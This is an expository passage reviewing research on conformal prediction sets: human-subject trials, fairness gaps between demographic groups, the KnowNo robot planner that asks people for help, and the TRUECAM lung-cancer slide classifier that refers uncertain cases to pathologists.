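In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised trial to test whether prediction sets help people. The main experiment had 450 paid participants and three tasks. Some participants named everyday objects photographed from odd angles and shown for 0.22 seconds (20 options). Others identified the emotion in a Reddit comment (10 options), and the rest identified the type of a name in a Wikipedia sentence (20 options).

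For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set made with RAPS. The researchers matched the two kinds of set for coverage and told participants the coverage level. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference in average accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

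| Task | Average conformal set | Top three against no help | Conformal against no help | Conformal against top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Conformal sets improved accuracy on all three tasks, and by more than a fixed list with the same coverage did. People with conformal sets were significantly faster than the others only on the names task.

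Most of the benefit came from one-label sets. In a follow-up on the emotions task, 50 new participants saw larger sets, averaging 2.77 labels, and their accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 59.1% for the first group. The two groups did about equally well on sets of the same size, but the second group saw fewer single-label sets. Unaided participants also did worse on the inputs that got large sets, so a large set can signal that a case is hard for people as well as for the model.

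The weak point of the result is that the model alone did better than people using its sets on both emotions and names. People did better only on objects. On emotions, the model's top label was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% for people. The emotion sets missed the true label for about 8% of comments, while participants were wrong on 41%, so at least four-fifths of their errors occurred when the set contained the true label. The display didn't rank the labels or show their probabilities, which would have helped people choose.

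These participants had no information that the model lacked. Hullman and colleagues point out that automation should give the best decisions in that situation. The case for showing sets to people is therefore strongest for experts with extra information, such as a doctor who has examined the patient.

The trial also had no group that saw only the model's top label. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in a large online experiment, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, and their results were less favourable to conformal sets. On easy images, people who saw the sets were no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate, than people who saw the top label or a fixed-length list. Sets had some advantage on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. Together, the two studies support showing sets for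 hard inputs, while the top label seems enough for easy ones.

### Equal coverage and unequal help

Average results can hide differences between groups of people being classified. If a model is less accurate for older faces, a single cutoff will usually produce sets that contain the correct label less often for those faces. Calibrating each age group separately evens out this coverage, much as separate cutoffs do for classes, but it requires larger sets for older faces and smaller ones for younger faces. If small sets help users most, this widens the gap in users' accuracy between the two groups.

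Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether prediction sets improve people's guesses equally for different groups. The 600 participants guessed people's occupations from photographs or short biographies, or emotions from voice recordings. The researchers measured fairness by comparing the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Compared with no help, sets with equal coverage across groups multiplied these odds by 1.37 for photographs of younger people and by 0.91 for photographs of older people. The ratio of these two figures is 1.51, and a ratio of 1 would mean the sets helped both groups equally.

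| Task | Cutoffs | Largest coverage gap between groups | Largest gap in average set size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | One | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Separate | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| Biographies | One | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Separate | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
| Voices | One | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
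| Voices | Separate | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

On every task, separate cutoffs made coverage more equal across groups but widened the differences in how much the sets helped each group. The individual numbers are less certain. The ratio compares the most-helped group with the least-helped one, so it can't fall below 1, and chance differences between groups push it up. The apparent harm to older people was not statistically significant. Like the first trial, the experiment found that sets usually improve accuracy, but the two share a lead author, so this isn't an independent replication.

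Equal set sizes don't guarantee equal help either. The researchers also tested a non-conformal method that fixes the average set size. On the biographies, its sets for women and men differed in average size by only 0.01 labels, yet the ratio was 1.34.

In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, extended this work using language models in place of people. They call equal final outcomes substantive fairness, as opposed to equal treatment along the way. They gave the models the same kind of task with and without prediction sets, and expressed the ratio as a percentage above 1, so 1.26 becomes 26%. Collecting 60,000 answers cost as little as $1, while each human experiment had cost about £1,500 in payments.

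With language models in place of people, separate cutoffs were again less fair on all three earlier tasks, but the sizes of the effects differed widely from those for people. On voices, the models' figures were 11% with one cutoff and 79% with separate ones, compared with 1% and 28% for people. On biographies, the models' figures were nearly equal, at 6.9% and 8.1%, compared with 12% and 33% for people. Matching the direction of the human results on all three tasks would happen by chance one time in eight, so this is modest evidence that a language model can stand in for people. Liu and colleagues recommend using one only for a first comparison before human trials.

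They then compared five conformal methods on four datasets, adding one on incomes grouped by race. In every dataset, outcomes tended to be fairer with methods that had more equal set sizes and less fair with methods that had more equal coverage, though each trend rests on five points. Backward conformal prediction, which limits set size and lets coverage vary, was fairest on average, but its sets were large on average and improved accuracy least. Clustering labels by difficulty, as Ding and colleagues did for rare classes, was a close second in fairness and more helpful, because it shares cutoffs across demographic groups.

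Liu and colleagues conclude that designers should prioritize equal set sizes across groups over equal coverage. That is reasonable when users can consider labels outside the set, as participants in the human trials could, but riskier when later steps can use only the labels in the set. For example, if a program discards every diagnosis outside the set, a group with 80% coverage loses the right diagnosis in one in five cases, however small its sets are.

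### Robots that ask for help

A machine can use a simple rule, which is to act when the set has one option and ask a person otherwise. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a robot planner called KnowNo on this rule. Told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, the robot should ask which. KnowNo works as follows:

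1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here".
2. The language model assigns a probability to each option, as in a multiple-choice question.
3. KnowNo keeps the options whose probability reaches a calibrated cutoff.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and the person stops the robot if the right option is missing.

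If the person always answers correctly, the plan fails only when the set lacks the right option, so the guaranteed coverage rate is also a guaranteed minimum success rate. The researchers calibrated on 400 scenarios and raised the coverage target slightly so that the guarantee holds for 99% of calibration sets.

In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks. It scores each task by the lowest probability the model assigned to any of the correct steps. If that step passes the cutoff, all the others do too, so the robot can apply the same cutoff one step at a time.

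The table shows two tests on real robots, one sorting toy food and the other handling objects in an office kitchen. The comparison method adds options until their stated probabilities reach a total that the researchers chose to match KnowNo's planning success.

| Test and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (75% target) | 76% | 74% | 92% |
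| Sorting, adding up probabilities | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (85% target) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, adding up probabilities | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer requests, but it still asked for help in most trials. When sorting, it asked at 58% of the steps. Its language model, PaLM 2, was from 2023, and a better one should ask less often. With the weaker GPT-3.5, KnowNo still planned correctly in 87% of the kitchen tasks, but asked for help in 86% of them.

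The robot completed its task in well under 85% of the kitchen trials because the guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and the robot can still misidentify an object or drop it. The guarantee also treats all failures alike, although a person stopping the robot is much safer than the robot heating a metal bowl. The robot acted without asking in 33% of trials, and 13% of plans were wrong. The published totals don't show how many of the wrong plans it carried out without asking, but if it was all of them, 39% of its independent decisions were mistakes.

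KnowNo's single cutoff is meant to keep the average prediction set small. Ren and colleagues suggest minimising the number of requests for help as future work, and Wang and colleagues later studied this.

### A system for lung-cancer slides

TRUECAM applies the same division of labour to medicine. It sorts non-small cell lung cancers into two main types, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, using digital images of tissue slides. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study in June 2026, but the figures below come from the preprint, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

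The system adds three safeguards to an existing image model. The first screens out slides unlike the training data, and the second discards regions of a slide that don't help tell the two cancers apart. The third is split conformal prediction with the score 1 − p. The system treats a set with one label as a diagnosis and refers the case to a pathologist if the set contains both.

In the main test, the researchers trained an image network, Inception-v3, on slides from a US cancer archive. They calibrated on 100 patients and tested on 89 others, and repeated this with 20 trained models and 500 random splits for each. The original network misclassified about 14 of the 89 patients. With TRUECAM and a 95% target, fewer than four received a wrong diagnosis and about 15 went to a pathologist. That leaves about 70 correct diagnoses, compared with 75 before, so there were about ten fewer wrong diagnoses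 and five fewer correct ones. Part of the reduction in errors came from the improved image model rather than the conformal step.

At a 99% target, a version that kept all regions of the slide was wrong in 1.9% of the cases where it gave a single answer, compared with about one in eight without conformal prediction. The 1.9% is nearly twice the 1% error level because that level applies to all patients, while the misses fall only on those who receive a diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues report about six more correct single answers than with a rival method, a 23.4% increase, which implies about 32 correct answers among the 89 patients. Almost all the other patients were referred to a pathologist. With 100 calibration patients and a 99% target, the cutoff is the highest calibration score, so one unusual calibration patient can make the system refer most cases.

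Newer image models trained on a wide range of tissue slides made fewer errors and needed fewer referrals for the same coverage.

The researchers also mixed in an equal number of patients with other cancers, such as bladder cancer. Without screening, coverage fell to 47.8%, against a target of 95%. This is roughly expected, because neither lung-cancer label can be right for half of the patients, and 95% of the other half is 47.5%. The figure doesn't show how many patients with other cancers would get a false diagnosis, because a bladder-cancer slide with both labels counts as a miss but still goes to a pathologist.

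Screening restored most of the lost coverage, but to catch 99% of the other cancers, the system also had to reject 39% of the lung-cancer patients. TRUECAM therefore uses a looser screen and applies conformal risk control to the slides that pass. Risk control refers more cases when more unsuitable slides are likely to have passed the screen.

The published study also covers breast, brain and kidney cancers and includes a test with 46 cancer types, according to PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong university that led the work. A set of two or three labels out of 46 could give the pathologist a useful shortlist, whereas a set containing both lung-cancer types rules out neither.

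Zhang and colleagues did not test how pathologists work with the system. A pathologist may overrule a correct diagnosis or accept a wrong one, and the referred cases are probably harder than average. The accuracy of the final diagnoses is therefore unknown, and the researchers call for trials to measure it before hospitals use the system.
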